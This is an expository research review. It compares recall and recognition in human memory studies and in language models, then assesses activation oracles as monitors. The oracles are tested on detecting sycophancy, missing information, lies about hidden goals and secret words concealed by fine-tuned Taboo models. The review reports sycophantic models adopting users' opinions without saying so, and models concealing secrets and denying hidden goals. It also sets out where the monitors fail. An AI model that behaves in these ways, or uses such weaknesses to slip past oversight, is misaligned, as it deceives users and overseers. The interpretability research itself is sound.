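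Ambiguity seems to be part of the explanation. "Cooper" on its own may remind a student of any Cooper, whereas "author of The Last of the Mohicans, James Fenimore" leads to the novelist. In *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984), 24 students saw both common surnames like Cooper and unique ones like Kierkegaard. They failed to recognise about 35% of the common names that they later recalled, but only 1.4% of the unique ones. This fits a revised version of the theory, in which an ambiguous word has several entries in memory and the two tests may lead to different ones. The revision is still open to doubt, because Tulving and Watkins had found the usual failures with words that have only one dictionary meaning, such as "cactus". Muter replied that even these words can be ambiguous, since people know more than one kind of cactus.

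Word frequency can even change which test is easier. In an experiment by Reder, Anderson and Bjork that Muter discusses, people did better at recall than at recognition for common words, and the reverse for rare ones. The experimenters' explanation assumed that common words have more senses. But Tulving and Wiseman showed that both kinds of word fit their curve, which makes that explanation doubtful, though not the reversal itself. So an average gap between recall and recognition depends partly on which words the experimenter chose.

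### Naming a word from its definition

A language model also stores words, in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and researchers have begun to test it in the same way. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word that each one defined. One of the six, Qwen2.5-72B, had first reworded the definitions so that the models could not answer just by matching a dictionary entry seen in training. Each model had 21 attempts at each word, made up of its most probable answer and 20 random samples, and failed only if none of them contained an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15–29% of the English items and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design.

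They then asked the models to choose the word from four options, in four orders that placed the right word once in each position. A model counted as recognising a word if it chose correctly in at least three of the orders, and as not recognising it if it chose correctly in one or none. They left out words with two correct choices. Among the remaining naming failures, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. A model that guessed, with a fixed but random preference among the options, would count as recognising about 24% of the words, whereas the six models recognised 89% of the English words they had failed to name and 78% of the Chinese ones.

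One definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but it picked "unilateralism" from the four options whatever order they were listed in. It produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples when the prompt added that the word begins with "u", and in none of 20 more samples without the hint.

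### How much of the recognition is inference

A model could pass the four-option test by working out which word best fits the definition. To see how often this might happen, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, the wrong word that best fitted the definition. The models chose the decoy in at least three of the four orders for 27.6–41.2% of the items, depending on the model and language. These trials had no right answer to recognise, so the models must have based their choice on the definition and the options alone.

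When the right word was restored, the models chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Recognising the particular word accounts for at most this margin, because the right word also fits the definition better than the decoy. If we treat the decoy rate as the rate at which models pass without knowing the word, the ratio for the four models in this control falls from 10.0 to 6.0 in English and from 4.3 to 2.7 in Chinese.

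Stricter tests reduce the ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures further. When all three wrong options were close in meaning to the definition, the ratios for the six models were 5.7 to 1 and 3.2 to 1. When Xia and colleagues also required four of the models to define the word correctly, the ratios were 3.9 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. When failing either test or giving a mixed result counted as non-recognition, the Chinese ratio was 0.65 to 1, so unrecognised words were in the majority. Using rarer words raised the ratio. An extra set of 500 rare English words produced 643 recognised failures and 23 unrecognised ones, because the wrong options came from distant subjects and the models could rule them out without knowing the answer. The figure of 11.2 to 1 therefore reflects the choice of options as well as the models' vocabulary.

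### A hint in place of options

For this reason, Xia and colleagues rely mainly on a test without options, which resembles the category cues of 1966. After a model had failed 21 times, they gave it the first letter of the word (in Chinese, the first character) and drew 20 more samples. Some words would have turned up in those samples even without the hint, since a model may produce a word too rarely for it to appear in 21 attempts. They therefore also repeated the original question without the hint, a comparison they call a matched retry.

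| Share of failed words that the models then named | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct letter thus adds about 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese. This gain could come from the letter telling the model which of several fitting words the experimenter wants. Three annotators checked the English failures and confirmed that about half had only one good answer. On those items, the gain was still 50.5 points.

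It is less clear whether the models use the hint to retrieve a stored word or to search their vocabulary for words that fit both the definition and the letter. The models almost never completed the first letter of an invented word, but this doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because the prompt asked for a real word. The most informative comparison uses decoys that fit the definition as well as the right word does. Given the right word's first letter, the models produced that word in 62% of cases; given the decoy's first letter, they produced the decoy in 33%. The difference favours retrieval, but it rests on only 44 English items, its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 48 points, and the Chinese data show no difference.

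The hint also helped the models produce 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. So a model can fail an open question 21 times, fail the four-option question too, and still produce the word when given one letter. This is the strongest evidence in the study against treating a failed test as proof that a model doesn't know a word.

The models also could not tell which of the words they failed to name they would recognise. Xia and colleagues let them report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and these reports were about equally common whether or not the model recognised the word (the odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no relation). The models' confidence before trying to name a word predicted success slightly better when the researchers read it from the logits than when the models wrote it as a number. The probability of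 "Yes" to "would you recognize the exact word?" separated later failures from successes with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.70, while the written ratings reached at most 0.59.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap for facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when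 answering without reasoning first.

The definitions produce part of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each recall test would be counted as recalling only 75% of facts. Comparisons between popular and obscure facts are more persuasive, because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular, a difference of five points. Among the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones, a difference of 21 points.

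The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the order of the original text and 74% when they reversed it. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble producing one of the answers. Earlier researchers had often interpreted difficulty with reversed questions as a sign that models learn a fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues' conclusion needs some caution because inference can also help with multiple-choice questions, as the decoys showed.

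When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This gap suggests that reasoning does more than give the models extra chances to guess.

### What carries over to decoders

The basic argument about availability applies to decoders at least as well as to people. Tulving and Pearlstone needed two large groups of students to be sure that both sheets tested the same memories. A researcher can give a decoder the same activations with two different questions, and the first answer can't affect the second. If the decoder answers one question correctly because of the activations, they also contained that information when it answered the other. A failed open answer therefore doesn't show that the target model's activations lack the content.

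But a decoder can fail in more ways than a person searching their own memory. The researcher may have copied activations from a layer or token where the word isn't represented, or the decoder may never have learned to read the way the word is represented. A hint can help only if the copied activations represent the word and the decoder can read them.

Hints also need a different control for a decoder. In the definition task, it mattered little that the model combined the letter with what it already knew, because the task tested the model's own vocabulary. But a decoder can use its own vocabulary to guess the secret word. If it is told that the word is an everyday noun beginning with "m", it may answer "moon" without using the activations. The researcher should therefore ask the same question, with the same hint, about activations from a model with a different secret. Only the difference in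 how often the decoder names the original word counts as information from the activations. Reasoning before answering carries a similar risk, because the decoder may draw a conclusion that the target model never drew, as in the example of the Irish user.

The decoy result gives reason to distrust a correct "yes". There is little risk that the decoder infers the answer from the question "Is the secret word 'moon'?", because the question contains no evidence that the word is "moon". The risk is greater with "Is the model flattering the user?" If the conversation is about a user's first poem, the decoder may recover that topic from the activations and infer that flattery is likely, whatever the target model is doing. A suitable decoy would be a conversation on the same subject in which the model gives honest criticism. If the decoder answers "yes" just as often there, its answers don't help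 determine whether the model is flattering the user.

Open questions usually score lower than yes/no questions because candidate answers compete, but they can also score higher. The human experiments show that a question can name the right answer and still lead people to the wrong information. A decoder could make the same mistake. When a researcher asks whether the target model is being flattering, the word "flattering" could lead the decoder to look for compliments in the text, because it saw yes/no questions of that kind in training. Open questions have outperformed yes/no questions in decoder experiments with invented personas. According to Tulving, recall can exceed recognition only when the cues differ. To check for such a difference, a researcher can therefore repeat the open question in full, add the candidate answer and ask whether it is correct. If the yes/no score rises to the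 level of the open one, the original yes/no question probably left out a cue that the decoder needed.

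## Safety questions put to activation oracles: "No" by default, and answers too vague to check

A sycophantic language model adopts its user's opinion and argues for it, usually without mentioning the user. Its text can look just like that of a model that held the opinion anyway, so sycophancy is an obvious thing to ask an activation oracle about. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post from March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked about sycophancy, missing information and arithmetic, using the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for the Qwen3 models. Most of the answers were of little use. In June, Bauer and colleagues objected that these oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which hides information present in the oracles' scores. The objection is correct about accuracy, but it explains less of the earlier result than it seems to.

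### Twenty replies to everyday disputes

The sycophancy test used Scruples, a collection of anecdotes by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched its answer from A to B when they added a hint about the user's preference. From these they made a test set of ten prompts with the hint and ten without. In the ten with the hint, the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before answering) gave reasons for B but never mentioned the user's preference. They gave the oracle middle-layer activations from various points in the prompt and the reply, and asked it questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

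At most of these points, the answers gave little information. When the oracle read the whole reply, its AUC was 0.60. (The post's summary gives about 0.55, but in the body that figure is for a different test, predicting whether the model would answer A or B.) A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its own training cases. A probe has thousands of adjustable numbers and can fit a small set of cases partly by chance, so 0.77 is only weak evidence that sycophancy could be detected from the activations at all.

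### Half right by answering "No"

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests for activation oracles, several of them adapted from the March post. They report that on a sycophancy test in which the oracle reads activations from the chain of thought, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. If the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, this AUC corresponds to

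d′ = √2 · z(0.83) ≈ 1.41 × 0.954 ≈ 1.35,

and an oracle with a neutral criterion would then get

Φ(1.35 / 2) ≈ 75%

of the answers right. The habit of answering "No" therefore cost the oracle all of the 25 points by which it could have beaten guessing.

Only an extreme criterion could lower accuracy this much. With this d′ and equal numbers of sycophantic and independent replies, accuracy falls to about 50% only when c is near 3, where the oracle answers "yes" for about one in a hundred sycophantic replies. Bauer and colleagues also found that rewording a question changed accuracy much more than it changed AUC, as one would expect if the wording mainly moves the criterion.

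It is less clear whether the oracle requires a lot of evidence to report sycophancy or is biased toward the word "No". Reversed questions like those of Dong and colleagues would settle this. An oracle biased toward "No" would also answer "No" to "Did the model reach this conclusion independently of the user?", so a researcher using that question would record sycophancy in every reply.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that some threshold will work well, either. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an activation oracle read the activations of eight models that denied having a hidden goal, and its AUC for telling their lies from honest answers was between 0.80 and 1.00. At a threshold that flagged only 2% of honest answers, the oracle caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven models, but only 18 of 282 (6%) from the eighth. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width,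 an AUC of 0.80 would mean catching about 19%. Some of the honest answers must have had unusually high scores, which hardly affects the AUC but forces the threshold up.

### Why bias does not settle the disagreement

Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance results in the March post largely to the "No" default. This can't fully explain the sycophancy result, because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC, which a constant preference for "No" doesn't change.

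Bias could still have affected the AUC, because Jakkli and colleagues don't say which scores they used to rank the replies. If they used the bare yes/no answers, the AUC reduces to (1 + H − F)/2, which depends on the criterion. An oracle with a d′ of 1.35 and a criterion of about 1.45 would then get an AUC of 0.60. Sampling error could also account for the gap. With ten cases of each kind, the standard error of an AUC of 0.60 is about 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85 and includes the later figure.

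The two tests also differed in substance. In the March test, all the sycophantic replies came from prompts with a hint and all the others from prompts without one, so an oracle could have scored well by detecting the hint, whether or not it had influenced the model. That should have made the test easier, but the oracle still did badly. The March test also used activations from halfway through the network, whereas Bauer and colleagues later found that oracles do best with a layer about 62% of the way through. The target model was probably different too, since Bauer and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B in the experiments where they name the model.

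Larger tests on newer models have given AUCs closer to 0.60 than to 0.83. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) follows Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy scheme, using Qwen3.6-27B. Every prompt includes the user's opinion, and the negative cases are those in which the model kept its own view. The replies contain no visible reasoning. A newer oracle, which receives activations from every layer, had an AUC of 0.638 on 400 of these cases. If positive and negative cases were equally common, the standard error is below 0.03, so chance does not explain the gap from 0.83.

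The missing reasoning might matter, because a chain of thought gives an oracle many more activations to read and much more text to recover from them. On the same 400 cases, two models judged the transcripts without access to the activations. Qwen3.6-27B itself, judging as an outsider, had an AUC of 0.608, and the larger GLM-5.3 had 0.697. The activations therefore gave the oracle no advantage over a strong model given only the text.

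In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour and collected new replies from it. The AUC of the unchanged oracle rose to 0.829. GLM-5.3 also improved, to 0.799, so some of the rise came from the text of the new replies. An AUC for sycophancy therefore seems to depend on the decoder, the target model and the set of cases. A model card hosted by FriendliAI gives AObench scores for another target, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An oracle trained by the original recipe scored 0.648 on sycophancy, and one trained by a version of the improved recipe scored only 0.557. Of the five oracle scores on unmodified target models, 0.83 is the outlier. The "No" default explains why an oracle with that AUC was right only half the time, but not why the AUC varies so much.

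### Identical words, different activations

Jakkli and colleagues designed their missing-information test to rule out text inversion. They wrote 25 pairs of problems. For example, one version of a problem might give the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its floor area, although the question required the dimensions. They took 54 fragments from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", whose wording gave no clue as to which version the model was solving. The oracle read the activations at these fragments in three conditions.

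| Problem given to the target model | Words at the point of reading | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and third rows use the same words, but the model computed its activations with a different problem in its context. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. The percentages correspond to 32 and 31 cases, so in the one exception the oracle must have reported missing information for the complete problem but not for the incomplete one.

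Jakkli and colleagues also report that the oracle identified the missing information in 0 of 54 cases. (The summary of the post has 1 of 54, perhaps because of the one verdict that changed.) This figure counts answers that correctly named what was missing, such as the dimensions of the pool, which requires an open-ended answer. The 57% and 78% are higher because they count any answer that said something was missing, which is in effect a yes/no judgment. Even the 78% isn't worth much, since the oracle also said something was missing from 59% of the complete problems.

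If we treat the first two rows as false alarms and hits, d′ is 0.53 and c is −0.50. The negative c means the oracle leaned towards "yes" here, so "No" is not its default for every question. "Is the model missing any information?" may encourage a "yes", especially when a request to name the information follows. When the wording is identical, d′ falls to about zero, which suggests that the oracle had been responding to differences in wording.

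The test controls well for the text but not for what the activations represent. Nobody trained a probe to check that the activations at these neutral words represented the gap in the problem. The copied words came from a model that had all the information, and because the target model appeared to have written them itself, it may have continued as if nothing were wrong. Jakkli and colleagues describe the model as visibly confused in its own reasoning on the incomplete problems, but Bauer and colleagues say that the model doesn't recognise the gap in their adaptation of the test. If it doesn't, the activations might contain nothing for an oracle to report.

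AObench includes a more general test of whether an oracle's answers change when the same tokens come from different contexts. According to the model card, the oracle trained by the original recipe scored 0.756 and the newer one 0.911, so oracles of both kinds respond to more than the words. But answers only have to differ to count, so an oracle that invented a new detail for each context would also score well.

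### "10", "12" and the default answer

In the arithmetic test, Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model problems with several nested operations and no room to reason, and asked the oracle an open-ended question about which number the model was about to produce. The correct answers to four of the problems were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. The oracle replied "the number 10" for all four when the question was worded one way. With another wording, it replied "value of 12" for two and "value of 123456789" for a third. It gave the same numbers even when the problem was 1 + 1.

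On the harder problems, the activations may have held little information about the right answer. A model that writes numbers digit by digit needs to have settled only the first digit before it starts, and it may well have been about to give a wrong answer. These explanations don't apply to 1 + 1. The repetition is consistent with a strong preference for a few default answers, which can coexist with information about the right number. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but they did not check. They could have tested whether "909" scores higher on activations from the problem whose answer is 909 than on activations from the others.

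### Vague answers and invented ones

Most questions about a model's reasoning don't have a single correct word as their answer. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning in geometry, physics, logic and other subjects. They asked whether the model was missing information, uncertain or considering alternatives, and in each case what the details were. Claude Opus, acting as judge, classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. For instance, the oracle said that a model working on a long sum was "uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation", which is true of almost any model checking its work.

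When the answers were specific, they were often false. One target model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle when some are identical, but the oracle described it as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Another was working out how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, but the oracle described it as uncertain about "the exact number of fish in the pond" and considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

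Vague answers and invented details can both be explained by how much evidence a decoder needs before it makes a specific claim. Suppose the decoder has a best specific guess for each set of activations. It states the guess if the evidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise says something general. In a hypothetical example with 100 sets of activations, a decoder with a high threshold makes 20 specific claims, of which 12 are right and 8 wrong. With a lower threshold it makes 80, of which 28 are right and 52 wrong. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 16 correct details and 44 false ones, with no change in the evidence. Which setting a researcher prefers will depend on whether they count correct details or false ones. The conference version of the March study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes this trade-off, reporting that the oracles' answers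 are often vague and that the oracles hallucinate with confidence "when pushed to be specific".

The judge also has a criterion for accepting an answer. A lenient judge will accept "the model is uncertain about its calculations" for nearly every piece of mathematical reasoning, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both high, just as they are when the answer to every yes/no question is "yes".

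Not every error fits this explanation. A higher threshold would have kept the oracle from mentioning fish, but no threshold would have led it to the ice cubes. The BANANA answer is an intermediate case. To count the arrangements of a set in which some objects are identical, you divide by the factorial of the size of each identical group, and textbooks often illustrate this with the letters of "BANANA". The oracle seems to have recovered the method from the activations and supplied its most familiar example. This is also a default answer, but it is harder to spot than a "10" that appears every time because it depends on the topic.

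The answers to open-ended questions were much better when researchers had steered the activations toward a specific concept. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for "pirate" to a target model's activations, at a strength that left its text almost unchanged. A language model that read the text did not detect the change, but the oracle described the target model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". This example covers only one concept, but it shows that an open-ended question can get an informative answer when the evidence in the activations is strong.

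### Why a model changes course

The March study also compares open and multiple-choice questions. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and go back over a step. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 of these interruptions where the words just before didn't make the reason obvious, and asked the oracle open questions about what was wrong. They judged about 10% of the answers to be correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% were left.

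With four options, the oracle did far better, picking the right description of the turn in 66% of cases. A language model that saw only the same few words picked it in 47%. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is 10 correct answers against 7, which could easily be due to chance. The 47% is also well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the options must have contained clues to the answer, as the decoys did in the experiments on naming words. Detection theory predicts the direction of the oracle's rise from 10% on open-ended questions to 66% on multiple-choice ones. A d′ of 1.4 gives about 67% with four options and about 10% with some 200 candidates. But the multiple-choice questions asked for the type of turn, for example whether the model was torn between two results, while the open-ended ones asked for the specific doubt, so the two scores don't measure the same thing.

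To test whether the correct open-ended answers came from the activations, Jakkli and colleagues edited the model's earlier reasoning in 15 cases but left the words at which the oracle read the activations unchanged. In one case, the model had originally checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked only the last digit. The oracle correctly changed its answer from algebraic identities to doubts about the other digits, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the words where it was reading. The oracle updated correctly in 8 of the 15 cases, and each time its new answer repeated a nearby keyword. In the other 7, it kept its old answer or gave a wrong new one. Since the oracles were trained largely to recover nearby words, this is good evidence that text inversion explains many of the correct answers. It doesn't show that text inversion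 explains all of them, because the edits always put the new reason close to the words being read.

The oracles in this experiment read only a few tokens, sometimes just a full stop and "Wait". Bauer and colleagues found that oracles answer better when they read more. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last token's activations and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 tokens, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. Hallucinations also became rarer, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The extra activations give the oracle more evidence, so it can improve without becoming more cautious. The March results therefore partly reflect how little the oracles had to read, although 2.10 out of 5 is still a poor score.

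### What better training data changed

Bauer and colleagues trace much of the vagueness to LatentQA, the set of questions about system prompts in the original training mix. They think the activations often don't contain the answers, but training still rewards the decoder for producing them. The decoder therefore does best by giving the most common answer for that kind of question, which will be either a generic phrase or a confident guess. The questions are also about what someone wrote in a prompt, whereas researchers usually want to know about the model's own reasoning.

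As a replacement, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought into two parts and write a question about the second. The answer had to be hard to work out from the text of the first part (targetedness) but plausibly recoverable from its activations (solvability). Sonnet can only estimate solvability, because it cannot see the activations and what the target model will write next may not yet be determined at that point.

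The new questions raised the overall AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, when combined with activations from more layers, training text written by the target model, and stronger injection. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so the answers became less vague but remained far from precise. Bauer and colleagues write that the new questions at first appeared to increase hallucinations, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that a judge could mark as false. Allowing for this, they report a steady improvement from 68.8% to 84.6% on a scale where higher is better. The first change looks like a lower criterion, and the later ones look like real gains in sensitivity. However, the scale also averages in tests of number prediction and missing information, so it doesn't measure hallucination alone.

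The model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B compares an oracle trained by the original recipe with a newer one. The newer oracle scored much higher for specificity (0.858 against 0.614) and about the same for avoiding obvious inventions (0.738 against 0.747). If only its threshold for giving a specific answer had changed, inventions should have increased, so it probably extracts more information as well. Its higher AUC for missing information (0.891 against 0.723) supports this. The card warns that confident phrasing doesn't indicate correctness, and reports a rate of 0.754 for plausible but wrong answers on the hallucination test. The two oracles differ in several respects besides their questions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new data alone.

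Some of the other changes are in doubt. In one version of the paper, Bauer and colleagues report a gain from feeding the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one, but in the conference abstract they say that using several layers brought no substantial improvement. They also tried to train the trade-off directly by rewarding answers that were specific, falsifiable and not clearly wrong. This raised some scores and lowered others. They blame the language models used as judges, which could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with explicit instructions. They had more success with a filter applied after training, which keeps only the answers that repeated samples agree on and so works like a stricter criterion.

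Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and do not consider it strong evidence. They point out that even if the result held up, an oracle would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains a piece of information. But for monitoring a model whose text is available, an oracle would have no advantage over reading the text.

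## Secret words: naming freely, choosing from a list, and describing without a question

Reading a model's activations has a clear advantage over reading its text only if the text leaves something out. Researchers create such cases by fine-tuning Taboo models, which hint at a secret word but never write it. Because the researchers know the word, they can score an answer without a judge.

Karvonen and colleagues were the first to try an activation oracle on these models. They took 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own secret word, and sent them demands such as "What is the word?", which the copies had learned to deflect. They asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For the other 79%, we can't tell from an open question whether the oracle found nothing or found the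 word and wrote something else.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran a much larger test. They used four oracles, one each for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. For each oracle, they combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target model (such as "Hint me") and three wordings of the question, giving 6,000 cases per method. The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt, before the target model had written any hints, so an oracle that only reconstructed the nearby text would answer wrongly. An oracle without activations would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

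### One question, two ways of reading the answer

Torrielli and colleagues compared free naming with forced choice. The oracle gets the same activations and the same question in both, and only the way the software reads its output differs. In free naming, the oracle writes its most probable answer, and the software takes the first of the 20 words that appears in it. In forced choice, the software computes how probable each of the 20 words would be as an answer and picks the highest. The oracle is never given the list, so the list can't help it recall the word the way the printed category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students.

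| Target model | Free naming | Choice among 20 | d′ implied by the choice | Equal candidates that would explain free naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 2.3 | about 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 1.9 | about 190 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 2.1 | about 360 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 2.0 | about 40 |

The percentages are measurements, and the last two columns are calculated from the formula for m candidates. Forced choice raises the score on every oracle and more than doubles it on two.

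Providing a list also changes the oracles' ranking. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B is the worst of the four at free naming but the second best with a list, while the one for Gemma-3-27B drops from first to third. The implied d′ is close to 2 for all four, so they seem to extract similar amounts of information from the activations and to differ mainly in how readily they output it. Free naming alone would not have shown this. The result also suggests that the 21% in the original experiment, which used the same oracle for Gemma-2-9B, depends more on how readily the oracle outputs information than on how much it extracts.

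Forced choice provides a useful measure of confidence, the chosen word's share of the probability that the oracle gives to all 20 words. This measure had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.96 for telling right answers from wrong ones. For every oracle, at least nine in ten of the more confident half of answers were right. The 6,000 cases are not independent, since each secret word and its target model are used in 300 of them. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also resampled whole words, and forced choice had a higher AUC than the free-text methods in all 1,000 resamples.

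### Why "secret" beats "moon"

Some number of equally plausible candidates will fit almost any free-naming score, so the last column of the table is not yet evidence for the formula. The oracles' errors can test it. If the oracle for Gemma-3-27B had chosen among about 40 equally plausible words, 19 of the 39 wrong words would have been on the list, and nearly half of its errors should have been listed words. For Qwen3-8B, the share should have been about a fifth.

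The formula fails this test badly. On Qwen3-8B, 98% of the oracle's wrong answers named none of the 20 words, as did nearly all of those from the other three oracles. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, often copying the word from the question they were asked. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote nothing in 14% of cases. The oracles therefore give a few generic answers in place of the right word, rather than confusing it with many similar nouns. Detection theory predicts this for an answerer with strong defaults.

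Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gap to surface form competition, a term Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2021. The probabilities of all the strings a model could write add up to 1, so each plausible string leaves less for the others. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, "password" 15%, "moon" 12%, and the other 19 words on the list a combined 8%. In free naming, it answers "secret". In forced choice, only the listed words count. Their probabilities total 20%, so "moon" gets 12/20, or 60%.

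The term originally described different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC". "Secret" is not another name for "moon", so "default answer" may be a more accurate description. Either way, the list adds no information about "moon" and only removes the words the model was choosing over it.

However, the list doesn't always help. On Gemma-3-27B, free naming succeeded in 43% of cases and forced choice in 55%. Forced choice found the word in 32% of the cases where free naming had failed, which accounts for 18 of the 55 percentage points. The other 37 points must come from the 43% of cases where free naming had succeeded, so forced choice missed about one in seven of the words that the oracle had already named. On the other three oracles it missed almost none. One possible reason is that a free answer can lead up to the word with a phrase such as "The secret word is", whereas forced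 choice scores the bare word. The oracle would then be failing to recognise some words that it can recall, as Tulving's students did.

### Words that 20 attempts did not produce

Sampling many free answers can miss a secret word that the oracle would pick from a list. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers in every case, and in 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 named the secret word. When choosing from a list, the oracles still picked the right word in 23% to 30% of these failures. A fixed preference for one listed word can't explain that, because each word is the secret in only 300 cases. Even if all 300 were among the failures, an oracle that always chose that word would be right in only 8% to 11% of them.

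A model can fail to name a word in 20 free answers and still choose it from a list of 20. A word with a 3% chance of appearing in each answer will be missing from all 20 more than half of the time, since 0.97²⁰ is about 0.54. But 3% is enough to make it the most likely choice on a list where the other 19 words have a fraction of a percent each. Similarly, in the definition experiments, models that had failed 21 times produced the word after seeing its first letter.

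The averages also hide large differences between words. If we take the most common of an oracle's 20 answers as its guess, the oracle for Qwen3-8B named "moon" in 83% of cases and "rock" in 12%. The oracle for Gemma-3-27B named "rock" in 59% of cases and "song" in 5%, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B never named "song" or "wave". So a d′ of about 2 averages over words that an oracle identifies easily and words that it hardly identifies at all. How hard a word is varies between models, which suggests that the difficulty does not lie in the English word itself.

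Whether the secret word can be read also depends on the layer. In Qwen3.6-27B it was readable only between about layers 37 and 58 of 64, and in Gemma-2-9B only between about a quarter and half of the way through the model. An auditor who copied activations from the middle of Qwen3.6-27B would have found very little, with or without a list of candidate words.

### Which free answers to believe

An auditor looking for an unknown secret usually has no list of candidates, so she has to decide which free answers to trust. The oracle's stated confidence doesn't help her do this. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" practically every time. Across the four oracles, the AUC of the stated confidence was between 0.40 and 0.53. It was lowest for Qwen3.6-27B, whose oracle gave higher confidence on average to wrong answers than to right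 ones. In one example with the secret word "blue", that oracle gave 100% to both a right answer and a wrong one.

The oracles' logits contain information about confidence that the written number doesn't show. Torrielli and colleagues also had the oracles choose among five labels from "very low" to "very high", and read each label's probability from the logits. "Very high" was the most probable label in nearly every case, but its probability still separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.81, much as the logits do in oracles that always answer "No".

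Agreement among repeated answers works better. With 20 samples at a temperature of 1, the share of samples that gave the most common answer had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.89. The log-probability of a single answer did about as well on three of the oracles, and it needs one answer instead of 20. Both methods help the auditor decide which answers to check first, but neither increases the number of secrets named correctly, since the most common of 20 answers was right slightly less often than the single most probable one.

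She also has to choose the temperature carefully if she wants to read agreement as a probability. At 0.3, the oracle for Gemma-2-9B repeated itself so often that the gap between agreement and accuracy averaged 61 percentage points. The gap fell to 18 points at 1.0 and 4 points at 1.75. Torrielli and colleagues suggest setting the temperature so that average agreement matches accuracy on a few target models whose words are known, and found that five such words were enough.

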